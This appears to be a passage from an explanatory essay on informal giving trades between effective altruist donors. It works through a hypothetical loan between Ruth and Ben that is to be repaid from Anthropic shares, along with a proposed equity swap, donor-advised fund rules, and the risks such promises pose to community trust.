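Ben may leave the company, lose half his fortune in a crash or decide in June that Ruth's favourite group is useless. Ruth may feel cheated if the lobbying fails. If they haven't agreed whether Ben owes dollars or shares, they will disagree as soon as the share price moves. Ben could repay her more cheaply with matched shares from his DAF, but he would need legal advice first, because donors are not allowed to use DAF money for their own private benefit.

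A formal version can remove some of these doubts, but not the question of price. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when investors valued the company at about $60 billion, would have let an employee fund a charity immediately with another donor's cash. In return, that donor would have taken over the employee's interest in donated shares of equal value and waited for a chance to sell them. Anthropic was worth about 25 times as much at its IPO, so an employee who had swapped $100,000 of shares would have given up as much as $2.5 million of later giving, before accounting for dilution from shares issued since. The swap would have been a good bargain only if the charity could do about 25 times as much with a dollar then as it could now.

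Broken promises would hurt people besides Ruth. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* describes effective altruism as an unusually high-trust community, and raises the concern that the prospect of Anthropic money will tempt people to pitch employees all at once or to mislead them. Private debts between donors would further strain that trust. Promises that depend on one company's fortunes can fail, as they did for groups that hired staff because of FTX money in 2022.

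Trades are safest when they are small, both people write down the amount and the date, and neither is giving to a candidate. Ruth should also ask whether she would be content if Ben never paid. If she thinks the lobbying is worth at least $1 million to her own goals, she is risking only the other half.
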